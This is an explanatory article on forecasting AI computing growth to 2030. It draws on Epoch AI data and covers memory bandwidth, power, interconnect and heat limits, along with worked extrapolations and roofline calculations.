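# Forecasting the pace of computing progress: scenarios and the limits set by memory, data transfer, power and heat

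## What is being forecast, and what can slow it

Forecasting the pace of computing progress means estimating how much calculation people will be able to do at some future date, and how much money and energy it will take. The best-known trend is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, noted that the number of components on an integrated circuit had been doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the expected pace to a doubling about every two years. Moore's law describes past data on transistors per chip, and no law of physics guarantees that the trend will continue. Computers also need memory, links to move data, electricity, and a way to get rid of heat, and a shortage of any of these can limit a computer's performance even if its transistors are excellent.

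The pace of computing progress matters to forecasters of artificial intelligence because AI developers have improved their models largely by using more computation, both in training (producing a model from data) and in inference (running the finished model). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on AI hardware, and the H100 is a chip that performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, quadrupled its own computing in that year. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last. Yearly spending on AI chips and data centers is already close to $1 trillion, and once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, fourfold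 growth would require that spending to more than double every year. A forecast that extends AI's recent growth to 2030 therefore also assumes that memory production and power supply will grow enough to support it.

### Five measures of progress

"Computing progress" can mean at least five things, and in 2025 they grew at very different rates.

A chip's speed is the number of operations it can do per second. In AI, speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, estimated that this speed grew 36% a year. That is a long-run average, so growth in 2025 may have differed.

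Operations per dollar measures how much computing a buyer gets for the money. Epoch AI divides the combined peak speed of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. This gives speed per dollar, which can be converted to operations per dollar by multiplying by the number of seconds a chip will run before its owner retires it. The average speed per dollar of chips bought rose only 23% from 2023 to 2024, then rose 91% in 2025 as Nvidia's new Blackwell chips came to account for most of the spending.

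Energy efficiency can be measured in operations per joule or, equivalently, in FLOP/s per watt, since a watt is a joule per second. OpenAI disclosed that the power capacity of its data centers grew from 0.6 gigawatts (GW) to 1.9 GW during 2025. Epoch AI converts those figures into 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one H100. Power rose 3.2-fold and computing 4.4-fold, so each watt did about 1.4 times as much. Epoch AI had to assume which chips OpenAI was running, so part of the 1.4-fold gain comes from that assumption. The gain does agree with the historical rate in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

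The size of the largest single machine matters to anyone who wants to train a very big model in one place. At the start of 2025, the largest was xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. By late December, according to Epoch AI's list of large data centers, it was Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, with 470,000.

The world's total stock of computing, summed over all machines, tripled. This total counts chips that have been sold, but some of them are not yet running. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The computing added during 2025 was about 2.7 times the amount added during 2024, so annual additions grew at a rate close to that of the total stock, but not the same.

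A writer who reports that computing improved by 40% in 2025 and one who reports that it nearly quintupled could therefore both be right. The measures do fit together, though, through simple identities:

- total computing = power in use × operations per joule
- computing bought in a year = money spent on chips × performance per dollar

Growth factors multiply in the same way. OpenAI's 4.4 is the product of 3.2 for electricity and 1.4 for better chips. Most of the growth therefore came from running more chips, which a shortage of power or money would directly limit.

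All of these figures count peak speed, the number on the chip's specification sheet. Users get useful compute, the operations a machine completes after time lost waiting for data. Epoch AI cautions that real performance can differ substantially from peak speed, depending among other things on software and on how fast data moves through memory and between chips. The two can also grow at different rates. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, in November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

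### Where the four limits act

An AI model consists of billions of stored numbers, called weights. To run the model, a computer multiplies the weights by numbers that represent the input, adds up the products, and repeats this through many layers. Following one of those multiplications through the machine shows where memory, data transfer, power and heat impose limits.

The processor first has to fetch the weight from memory. In an AI chip, most weights are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor. Suppose a program reads each two-byte weight, uses it for one multiplication and one addition, and then discards it, so that it performs one operation per byte. A processor capable of 10^15 operations per second would then need 10^15 bytes per second to stay busy. No HBM delivers close to that much, so the processor would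 be idle most of the time. Programs avoid this by using each weight many times each time they fetch it. Memory limits computing both by how fast it delivers data and by how much data it holds. Supply is also a limit, since a chip maker that cannot buy enough HBM cannot ship the chip.

Then the processor does the multiplication, which is the only step that FLOP/s counts.

Large models do not fit on one chip, so chips usually have to pass partial results to one another over the interconnect, the links that join chips, servers and sometimes whole data centers. Each link has a bandwidth, measured in bytes per second, and a latency, the delay before the first byte arrives, which more bandwidth does not shorten. Chips that need a result can do little until it arrives. This is the data-transfer limit, and it gets worse as developers spread one job over more chips and longer distances.

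Every step so far uses electricity. A site's power capacity is the most it can draw at any moment, and chips that would exceed it can't be used until somebody builds a bigger connection or a generator.

Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat inside the building, and the cooling system has to remove the heat as fast as it is produced. If cooling falls behind, the chips have to slow down or stop. Heat became a harder problem after the mid-2000s, when shrinking transistors no longer kept power per square millimeter of chip constant.

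Slow memory and slow links lower the fraction of peak speed that a chip delivers. Scarce memory lowers the number of chips made, while scarce power and cooling lower the number that can run. A count of H100-equivalents sold would reflect only the limit on chips made, so it could stay high in a year when half of those chips sat in warehouses waiting for a grid connection.

### Amdahl's rule of balance

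Computer designers knew decades ago that a fast processor is wasted without matching memory and input-output (the traffic between a computer and its disks, tapes and networks). Gene Amdahl, who designed IBM's System/360 family of computers in the 1960s, expressed this as a numerical rule. As Bell, Gray and Szalay stated it in *Petascale Computational Systems* (2005), a balanced system needs one bit of input-output per second and one byte of memory for each instruction per second. This rule is distinct from the more famous Amdahl's law, which concerns how much a program can gain from many processors working in parallel.

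The input-output figure came from measurement. Amdahl and Anderson (2007), in *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law*, recount that Amdahl had workload histories from commercial, scientific, engineering and university computing centers, all of which showed one bit of input-output per instruction. Livermore Laboratory thought this could not be true and ran its own tests for a month. It found 1.1 bits during office hours and 1.0 at night, and nobody could explain why. Flynn (1991), in *Amdahl's Rule*, describes the Livermore study as lasting two months, with the higher reading at night. He warned that his notes were fuzzy, but both accounts put the ratio near one. The memory figure has a weaker basis. Flynn reports that Amdahl told him by telephone that the price of memory at the time had influenced the choice of one megabyte, and that two megabytes proved more reasonable on later machines.

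Bell and colleagues applied the rule to a machine doing 10^15 operations per second, which in 2005 meant a very large supercomputer. It would need a petabyte (10^15 bytes) of memory and 100 terabytes per second of input-output, which would take a million disks at the speeds of the day. They concluded that its processors would spend most of their time waiting. A single H100 now has roughly that speed, if one ignores the difference between an instruction and a FLOP, but no AI chip has close to a petabyte of memory.

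The old ratios do not carry over to AI because the right ratio depends on the work. SETI@home, which used volunteers' home computers to search radio signals, suited machines that did 100,000 or more instructions for each byte of input-output, while Bell and colleagues put most other scientific tasks well below 10,000. More memory can also reduce the need for data transfer. Kung (1985) described how a local memory that keeps frequently used data close to the processor reduces data transfer to and from the outside, and Amdahl saw the bits of input-output per instruction fall once virtual memory came into common use. The form of the rule does carry over, since each kind of work still requires some amount of memory and data transfer for each unit of processing speed. A forecast of speed alone leaves out these requirements.

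### Ceiling, slower rate, higher price

A limit can act on growth in three ways, and forecasts go wrong when they treat every limit as a wall.

Programs for IBM's System/370, the successor to System/360, used 24-bit addresses, which limited them to 2^24 memory locations, or about 16 million bytes. At one megabyte per million instructions per second, that much memory suits a processor that runs about 16 million instructions per second. Amdahl had privately estimated in 1969 that System/360 would need longer addresses to get past about 15 million. By Flynn's account, when the 370s reached 16 megabytes, faster processors got no more work done. Both stories rely on Amdahl's own recollection, and with his later figure of two megabytes the limit would have come at half that speed. The exact number therefore deserves little trust, but the mechanism is clear enough. Memory was the binding limit,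 the one that sets the outcome at a given date, so that relaxing any other changes nothing. The limit was specific to this design, and longer addresses would raise it.

More often a limit lowers the growth rate. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips by taking a larger share of it. When there is little left to take, Epoch AI argues, their growth will fall towards the rate at which the industry can produce chips. The total keeps rising, but slower growth makes a large difference over several years. Tripling every year for five years multiplies a stock by 243, while doubling every year multiplies it by 32.

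Finally, buyers may still get what they want but pay more for it. Rents for AI chips rose by about 30% in 2026, which Epoch AI attributes partly to tight supply but mostly to demand from the same two companies. Memory may be another example. According to a May 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, memory makes up nearly two-thirds of the component costs of AI chips, although putting more memory on each chip would raise that share just as higher memory prices would.

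When budgets are limited, higher chip prices slow the growth of computing. Large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI, and the performance a dollar buys has grown by about 45% a year before adjusting for inflation. Together, these rates imply that purchases of computing grow about 2.5-fold a year (1.7 × 1.45). Epoch AI measured the same rate for quarterly additions since 2024, though the match is partly luck, since capital spending also pays for buildings. If a shortage raised the price of every chip by 30% within a single year, the same budgets would yield growth of only about 1.9-fold that year.

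### Extrapolation, probability forecast and scenario

One way to forecast how much AI computing capacity the world will have at the end of 2030 is to extrapolate from a past growth rate. Starting from 20 million H100-equivalents and tripling every year for five years gives about 4.9 billion. This method is quick and often hard to beat over short periods, but it doesn't account for inputs such as power. If computing per watt keeps growing 1.4-fold a year, running those chips would take about 45 times as much power. Epoch AI puts the power capacity of AI data centers at about 30 GW at the end of 2025, so the extrapolation implies about 1,350 GW five years later.

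A probability forecast attaches odds to outcomes, for instance a 25% chance that the stock passes one billion H100-equivalents by the end of 2030. With enough such forecasts, anyone can later check whether events given a 25% chance happened about a quarter of the time. The error range around a fitted trend measures only the uncertainty about the past rate. For example, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 36% to 66% for the yearly growth in inflation-adjusted performance per dollar since 2023, based on twelve quarters of data. This interval is not an estimate of how likely suppliers are to sustain that growth.

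A scenario is a consistent set of assumptions about the inputs to computing, with the outcome calculated from them. In a simple example that Epoch AI calls a naïve illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. It would pass 100% during the sixth year, which is impossible, so at least one of the two growth rates has to change before then. The scenario is useful for showing this, even though Epoch AI attaches no probability to it.

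The same method applies to the world's stock of AI computing. Suppose that power for AI grows by 50% a year and efficiency by 40%. Computing then grows 2.1-fold a year, and 20 million H100-equivalents become about 800 million by the end of 2030, drawing somewhat under 230 GW. To be consistent, as the definition requires, the scenario must also include enough memory to build those chips, enough interconnect to keep them busy and enough cooling to run them. A critic who thinks 800 million is too high or too low can then say which assumption is wrong and recalculate with a different one.

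## Choosing a measure and fitting the baseline trend

A baseline forecast needs a quantity, an end date, and a stretch of past data from which to estimate the growth rate. The right quantity depends on the question. Estimating how large a model one company could train in 2030 requires the size of that company's biggest cluster, while estimating how much AI the whole world could run requires the total stock of chips. The total is easier to test against physical limits, because chips need memory, data links, power and cooling no matter who owns them. The worked example therefore forecasts the world's stock of AI computing, in H100-equivalents, from the end of 2025 to the end of 2030.

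Five years is a long horizon for this data. Total computing has grown at a fairly steady rate only since 2024, so a forecast to 2030 would cover more time than the record it is based on. Epoch AI avoided this when it extrapolated the size of the largest AI data center. Its record began in August 2024, and it ended the projection at April 2028 so that the projection would be no longer than the record.

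### Growth rates and doubling times

If a quantity starts at X and grows by a factor g each year, it reaches X × g^t after t years. Writers often give a doubling time instead. With the doubling time T in years, the conversions are:

- g = 2^(1/T)
- T = ln 2 / ln g

For example, Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. Nine months is 0.75 years, so the annual growth factor is g = 2^(1/0.75), or about 2.5. Converting back gives ln 2 / ln 2.5 = 0.693 / 0.916 = 0.76 years, or about nine months. Growth of 2.5x a year is an increase of 150%, so calling it "250% growth" overstates the pace.

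Analysts usually fit a trend by taking the natural logarithm of each value, which turns exponential growth into a straight line, and finding the line that best fits the points. If its slope is b per year, the annual growth factor is g = e^b. Epoch AI did this with ten successive records for the largest data center, some of them set by the same site as it expanded, and got 3.3x a year. It then reran the fit 1,000 times, each time shifting the sizes and dates at random by plausible errors. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the results were 2.3x and 5.1x a year. Over five years, the low rate multiplies capacity by 64 and the high rate by about 3,450, so this record alone is a very weak basis for forecasting the size of the largest data center in 2030.

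### Splitting growth into factors

A single growth rate is hard to argue about because it combines changes that have different causes. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress, Dean (2025) splits the growth of the world's AI computing into chip efficiency, at 1.35x a year, and chip production, at 1.65x. Together they multiply to 2.23x a year, which Dean rounds to 2.25x.

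Efficiency here means performance per unit area of silicon, and production means the total area made. Because chips are getting bigger, measuring efficiency per chip would count the extra silicon twice, as both efficiency and production. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin chip to do about six times as many operations per second as an H100, with about 2.4 times the silicon. Performance per unit area would then be 2.5 times as high after three years, which is growth of 1.36x a year, close to the long-run trend.

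Dean assumed that supplies of HBM and of advanced packaging (the step that joins processor dies and HBM into one AI chip) would limit production growth. After 2027, the forecast assumes that a shortage of silicon wafers, from which factories cut chips, will instead be the limit and slow production growth to around 1.25x a year. If efficiency keeps improving at the same rate, total growth drops to 1.69x a year. Because the forecast treats production and efficiency separately, it can account for the wafer shortage by changing only the production rate. Dean projected 100 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2027. Three more years of growth would bring that to about 480 million at 1.69x a year, or 1.1 billion at 2.25x.

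More factors connect the world's total to a single AI model:

- training compute = world's peak speed × developer's share × part of that share used for the run × length of the run × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips deliver, and Dean assumes 40%. A run on 100,000 H100s for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would use 10^5 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4, or about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of key findings is xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

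Some of these factors can grow only for a while. Dean forecasts that the leading developer's share of world computing will rise 1.5x a year, which turns 2.25x growth for the world into 3.4x for the leader, but that share can't exceed 100%. Utilization has the same limit, so raising it from 40% to 100% would multiply training compute by 2.5 only once. Longer training runs delay the finished model. A forecaster who extrapolates training compute directly implicitly assumes that all these factors can keep rising together.

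### Growth rates measured so far

The table lists the main trends. The single-chip rate comes from Rahman, and the rate for leading AI supercomputers comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025), which compiles public data on more than 500 systems. Epoch AI measured the other rates.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of a chip | long-run average | 1.36x | 2.3 years |
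| Performance per dollar of chips bought | 2023–2025 | 1.49x | 1.7 years |
| Computing capacity added each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5x | 9 months |
| Speed of leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.5x | 9 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest data center | August 2024–May 2026 | 3.3x | 7 months |
| Training compute of frontier language models | since 2020 | 5x | 5 months |

The rates get faster down the table because the later quantities also include growth in spending, cluster size, or the share of chips that one run uses. Owners of leading supercomputers got faster machines mostly by buying and powering more hardware. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of these machines grew 2.0x a year, and Epoch AI's summary of the same work put the doubling time of their cost at 13 months, or 1.9x a year.

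Performance per dollar rises in spurts when buyers switch to a new generation of chips, as they did with Blackwell. Epoch AI found that it grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, so a trend fitted to those months alone would have badly underestimated later growth. A longer comparison gives some support to the average in the table. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well, so performance per dollar grew roughly 49% a year over nine years. However, this compares only two hand-picked chips, and Epoch AI used a more cautious historical rate of about 30% in its analysis of developers' computing.

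The size of the largest data center also grows in jumps. As of June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2, at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, until the second half of 2027. Sites of about 3.5 million and 3.7 million would then bring the record back to trend by early 2028. A forecaster working in the summer of 2027 could easily mistake the pause for a slowdown.

The growth figure for training compute is the least current, because developers have disclosed little about their largest models since early 2025. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x a year. Pilz and colleagues cite 4.1x a year since 2010 for notable AI models of all kinds.

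### Errors that distort a baseline

Chips do more operations per second when the numbers are shorter. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and about half that on 16-bit numbers. A chart that uses 16-bit speeds for old chips, 8-bit for newer ones and 4-bit for the newest includes a fourfold increase from the change of format alone. Spread over six years, that adds 26% a year to the trend. Shorter formats help users when models work well enough at lower precision, but the gain is limited because four bits can't be halved many more times. It also arrives late, because past formats took three to four years to come into wide use.

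Two remedies are common. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts every chip to H100-equivalents by its 8-bit speed, so a new 4-bit mode adds nothing to the count. Epoch AI's study of price-performance instead multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, which gives the H100 nearly the same score at 8 bits as at 16. Either method works if the forecaster applies it to the whole series.

Mixing peak speed with achieved speed causes a similar error. If an early data point records a cluster's achieved speed, at 40% of peak, and a later one records the peak speed from a specification sheet, the series will include a false 2.5-fold gain. That is as large as a year of recent growth in capacity additions.

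Fitting one line across a change in growth rate is a harder mistake to notice. The TOP500 list, published twice a year, ranks the 500 fastest supercomputers submitted by their owners, using measured speed on a standard linear-algebra test. The combined speed of all 500 grew from about 1.2 teraFLOP/s (1.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s) in June 1993 to about 223 petaFLOP/s (2.23 × 10^17) in June 2013, or 1.83x a year. By November 2024 the total was about 11.7 exaFLOP/s (1.17 × 10^19). Growth since 2013 had averaged only 1.4x a year, and the doubling time had risen from about 14 months to two years. A forecaster in 2013 who extended the very regular trend of the previous twenty years would have overestimated the 2024 total roughly twentyfold. Averaging over the whole period gives 1.67x a year, which understates growth before 2013 and overstates it afterwards.

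The slowdown did not apply to all large computers. The performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5x a year from 2019 to 2025, and many of their owners never submit them to the TOP500. It therefore helps to fit the most recent years separately and check whether the newest points all fall on one side of the long-run line.

The growth trend for AI chips also changed. Quarterly additions of computing grew roughly 6x in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, fitted to the total stock since 2022, was 3.3x a year, and its estimate for Nvidia chips alone since 2019 was 2.3x. After five years, a stock growing 3.3x a year would be four times as large as one growing 2.5x a year from the same starting point.

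Part of the 3.3x may come from how the series starts. The sales data begin in 2022 and leave out chips sold earlier, and a running total that starts from zero rises steeply at first even if production is flat. If a factory makes one million chips every year, its total doubles in the second year and rises by half in the third. Coverage also widened in 2024, when Epoch AI's data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei start.

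Finally, a surge in spending can look like technical progress. According to Epoch AI's sales figures, quarterly spending on AI chips rose about 16-fold in constant dollars, from about $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to about $60 billion at the end of 2025. Performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5. Together they multiplied the computing power bought each quarter by about 40. On a logarithmic scale, where growth factors add up, spending accounts for three-quarters of that increase. Chips can keep improving while budgets stay flat, but a baseline that extends the fortyfold rise as if it were all technical progress assumes that budgets will keep multiplying too.

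Performance per dollar also depends on chip sellers' profit margins. Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, while its prices for Nvidia's chips include Nvidia's high margin. If Google's chips gained market share, measured performance per dollar would rise even if no chip got better.

### The baseline for the end of 2030

The starting stock is the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's sales data extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate, so the second digit of the starting figure is not very reliable.

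Epoch AI added up the rated maximum power of all those chips, about 12 GW, and multiplied it by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. The result is 30 GW, or 1.5 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. The 2.5 multiplier comes from one type of Nvidia server. The notes to Epoch AI's sales data give a multiplier of roughly two, which would make the total 24 GW. Both totals are the capacity needed to run every chip at full power at once, so actual consumption is lower. The example uses 30 GW.

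For growth, the best choice is the 2.5x a year since 2024. It leaves out the surge of 2023 and holds the number format fixed. It describes yearly additions, whereas the forecast concerns the stock, but the difference is small. The stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were new that year. If additions grow 2.5x a year from there, the stock grows 2.7x in 2026 and then settles towards 2.5x. The 2.6-fold growth in a year that Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 fits this. Adding up the yearly additions gives about 2.2 billion H100-equivalents at the end of 2030, and simply multiplying the stock by 2.5 each year gives 2.0 billion. The simpler method is accurate enough here:

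- computing: 20 million × 2.5^5 ≈ 2.0 billion H100-equivalents
- power: 30 GW × (2.5 / 1.4)^5 ≈ 550 GW, if computing per watt keeps improving by about 40% a year

Other defensible readings of the recent past give very different results:

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Stock at end of 2030 (H100-equivalents) | Power capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25x | Dean, efficiency × production | 1.2 billion | 320 GW |
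| 2.5x | Epoch AI, quarterly additions since 2024 | 2.0 billion | 550 GW |
| 3.0x | Epoch AI, total stock in 2025 | 4.9 billion | 1,350 GW |
| 3.3x | Epoch AI, total stock since 2022 | 7.8 billion | 2,200 GW |

The 2.5x rate may already be a little high. Epoch AI sees some sign of further slowing since 2024, though it is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips show up in sales. Retirements have little effect on the total, which would fall by about 1% if every chip sold before 2026 were scrapped by the end of 2030. Installation delays matter more, since a one-quarter lag would leave about a fifth of the chips sold not yet running.

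New York State's peak demand is about 31 GW. At the baseline rate, AI data centers would need about 18 times that by the end of 2030.

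## Estimating the memory limit: bandwidth, capacity and supply

The baseline of 2.0 billion H100-equivalents by the end of 2030 assumes enough memory to build those chips and keep them busy. Whether a chip stays busy also depends on the program it runs.

### The roofline rule

A program's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it does for each byte it moves to or from memory. If memory delivers B bytes per second and the program does I operations per byte, then one second's worth of data is enough for B × I operations. The processor also has a peak speed, P, so:

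- achieved speed = the smaller of P and B × I

*Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2009) calls this the roofline model because a graph of speed against intensity slopes upward and then goes flat at the peak. The corner is at I = P / B. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, an H100 does about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision and reads 3.35 terabytes (TB) per second, so its corner is at about 300 operations per byte. A program that does 100 operations per byte runs at a third of peak speed, while one that does 600 runs at peak and uses half the bandwidth.

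Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) applies the same rule to time, so that a job takes as long as its arithmetic or its data movement, whichever is longer. This assumes the chip can do both at once. If it had to do one after the other, the job would take at most twice as long as the rule predicts.

### Generating text on one chip

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion weights stored at one byte each takes up 70 GB, which just fits in an H100's 80 GB. The chip reads memory at 3.35 TB per second, so it can read those weights about 48 times a second and give one user at most 48 tokens a second. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, which makes 140 billion operations per token. At 48 tokens a second, the chip does 6.7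 × 10^12 operations per second, or 0.7% of its peak.

Serving many users at once (batching) raises this figure, because the chip reads each weight once and uses it for everybody. With 150 users, it would do 300 operations for every byte of weights, enough to keep the processor busy. But the chip also has to store a KV cache for each user, which holds intermediate results for every token already processed so that the model does not have to compute them again. A model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B saves about 160,000 numbers per token, so a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes about 1.3 GB at one byte per number. The H100 has only 10 GB left after loading the weights, enough for seven users. To give each of them one more token, it reads about 79 GB, which it can do 42 times a second. It therefore produces about 300 tokens a second in total, with the processor running at only 4% of peak.

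The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but 141 GB of memory and 4.8 TB per second of bandwidth. It has room for 54 such users and produces about 1,800 tokens a second. Its bandwidth is 43% higher than the H100's, its capacity 76% higher and its output six times as high, yet a count of H100-equivalents treats the two chips as equal. The user and output figures are upper bounds, since real systems need some memory as working space and never reach full bandwidth.

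Memory bandwidth matters much less when a model processes a prompt than when it generates text. The chip can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel, using each weight thousands of times per read from memory, and the same is true of training. Epoch AI calculated the times for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights stored at four bits each, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Processing an 8,000-token prompt takes about 1 millisecond of arithmetic per user, while moving the data takes about 0.9 milliseconds regardless of the number of users. Generating 1,000 tokens then requires reading the weights 1,000 times, which takes 868 milliseconds, plus half a millisecond per user for the stored context.

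Operators can process new prompts while other users' answers wait for data from memory. Epoch AI calculates that, with this overlap, arithmetic and data movement take equal time at about 870 users per rack. Adding users beyond that slows everyone down without increasing the total text produced. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the threshold falls to 130 users, because arithmetic grows faster than data movement as context gets longer.

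Real machines do worse than this. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs of a closely related Kimi model and found that chips reached 65% of peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of peak bandwidth. The estimated output of a rack fell from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. The 30% figure understates memory speed because it also includes the time chips spend sending data to one another.

### The memory wall

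Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, predicted that memory would come to determine the speed of ordinary computers. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small fast memory on the chip, and goes to main memory only for data that the cache lacks. If the cache can answer a fraction p of reads, then:

- average read time = p × cache time + (1 − p) × main-memory time

Wulf and McKee assumed that one instruction in five uses memory. Once the average read takes longer than running five instructions, the processor spends its time waiting for memory, and a faster processor doesn't help. If the cache handles 99% of reads in one cycle, this happens when a read from main memory takes about 400 cycles. Processors were getting about 80% faster each year and memory about 7%, so the delay measured in cycles grew about 1.7x a year. Wulf and McKee expected computers to reach this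 limit within about a decade. Larger caches postponed it, and processor clock speeds stopped rising much after the mid-2000s.

Their argument was about latency, but bandwidth usually matters more for AI programs because they read long runs of weights in a predictable order. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami and colleagues, 2024) found that over two decades the peak speed of server hardware had grown 3.0x every two years, while memory bandwidth had grown 1.6x. These rates are equivalent to 1.73x and 1.26x a year, and over twenty years they multiply speed by about 60,000 and bandwidth by about 100.

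The gap has continued to widen by some measures. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from the venture capital firm Wing, reports that low-precision arithmetic speed increased at least 56-fold from Nvidia's 2020 A100 to its Rubin chip, while bandwidth increased 11-fold. Part of that difference may come from shorter number formats, which also reduce the bytes a program has to read, so the gap has probably grown less than these figures suggest. SemiAnalysis finds that bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each generation of chips while memory latency has not improved, which mostly hurts services that try to generate text very quickly for a single user.

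### Bandwidth since 2022

The total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips has grown much faster than that of a single chip. In March 2026 Epoch AI reported that all the AI chips shipped since 2022 had a combined bandwidth of 70 million TB per second, growing 4.1x a year. It multiplied its estimate of each chip's quarterly shipments by that chip's bandwidth, then added up the results. The hardest part was separating H100s from H200s, which Nvidia's accounts combine. Epoch AI assumed that the H200's share of shipments followed an S-shaped curve and gave more weight to curves that agreed with six public clues, such as reports that the H200 entered mass production in mid-2024. When it varied its assumptions about which version of each chip had sold, 90% of the results fell between 68 and 75 million TB per second, with growth of 4.0x to 4.5x a year.

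Total computing grew more slowly over roughly the same years, at 3.3x a year according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Taken together, the two rates suggest that memory has been catching up. The specifications of the chips make that doubtful:

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Bandwidth per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 6.5 TB/s |
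| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| B200 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | 3.5 TB/s |

Dividing 70 million TB per second by 20 million H100-equivalents gives 3.5 TB per second for each, close to the H100's figure. The A100, which dominated Nvidia's sales before the H100, had nearly twice as much bandwidth per H100-equivalent. If A100s made up a large part of the early stock, bandwidth per unit of computing has fallen since 2022, whereas annual growth of 4.1x in bandwidth and 3.3x in computing would have made it rise by about a quarter every year. The most likely explanation for the mismatch is that the two trends cover different periods, or that one of them is distorted more by starting its running total at zero. It is safer to conclude that bandwidth has kept pace with 8-bit computing since the H100 than that it has grown faster.

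Memory bandwidth has not kept pace with 4-bit arithmetic. A B200 must perform about 1,100 operations per byte of memory traffic to reach its 4-bit peak. The newer GB300 does 50% more 4-bit arithmetic than the GB200 with the same bandwidth, though it has about 54% more memory capacity.

That extra capacity is useful for AI agents, which work with very long contexts. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* measured the 4.6-fold rise in the capacity to run agents with an index of how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. According to a Russian-language news article, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), each request has 262,000 tokens of stored context and adds about 1,000 new ones, and on this workload a GB300 counts as eight H200s. The GB300 has only about 1.7 times the H200's bandwidth and twice its memory, so much of the advantage must come from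 faster links between chips and from 4-bit arithmetic. In a test with a newer Kimi model, the GB300 achieved about half the throughput that the index predicted. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, since the step from the GB300 to Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, is a gain of only about 2.2x.

### Getting more from each byte

Developers can reduce the amount of data a model needs. Storing the 70-billion-weight model at four bits per weight halves its size to 35 GB. An H100 could then serve 34 users instead of seven, each with an 8,000-token context, and total output would rise nearly fivefold. This works only if the model stays accurate enough.

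Sparse models make memory a tighter limit relative to arithmetic. Kimi K2.6 uses only about 32 billion of its trillion weights for any one token, which cuts the arithmetic by a factor of about 30. But different users' tokens need different weights, so a chip serving a large batch still reads nearly all of them, and it has to store all of them in any case.

A developer can also reduce the demand on memory by doing more arithmetic. Kimi K2.6 compresses its stored context to about 33 kilobytes per token, a fifth of what the Llama-style model needs. Epoch AI estimates that, in exchange, it does roughly four times as many operations when it attends to that context. Speculative decoding also adds arithmetic to reduce memory reads. A small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass, so each reading of the weights can yield several tokens. Epoch AI estimates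 a gain of about 3 times for generating output and 1.6 to 2 times for a whole request.

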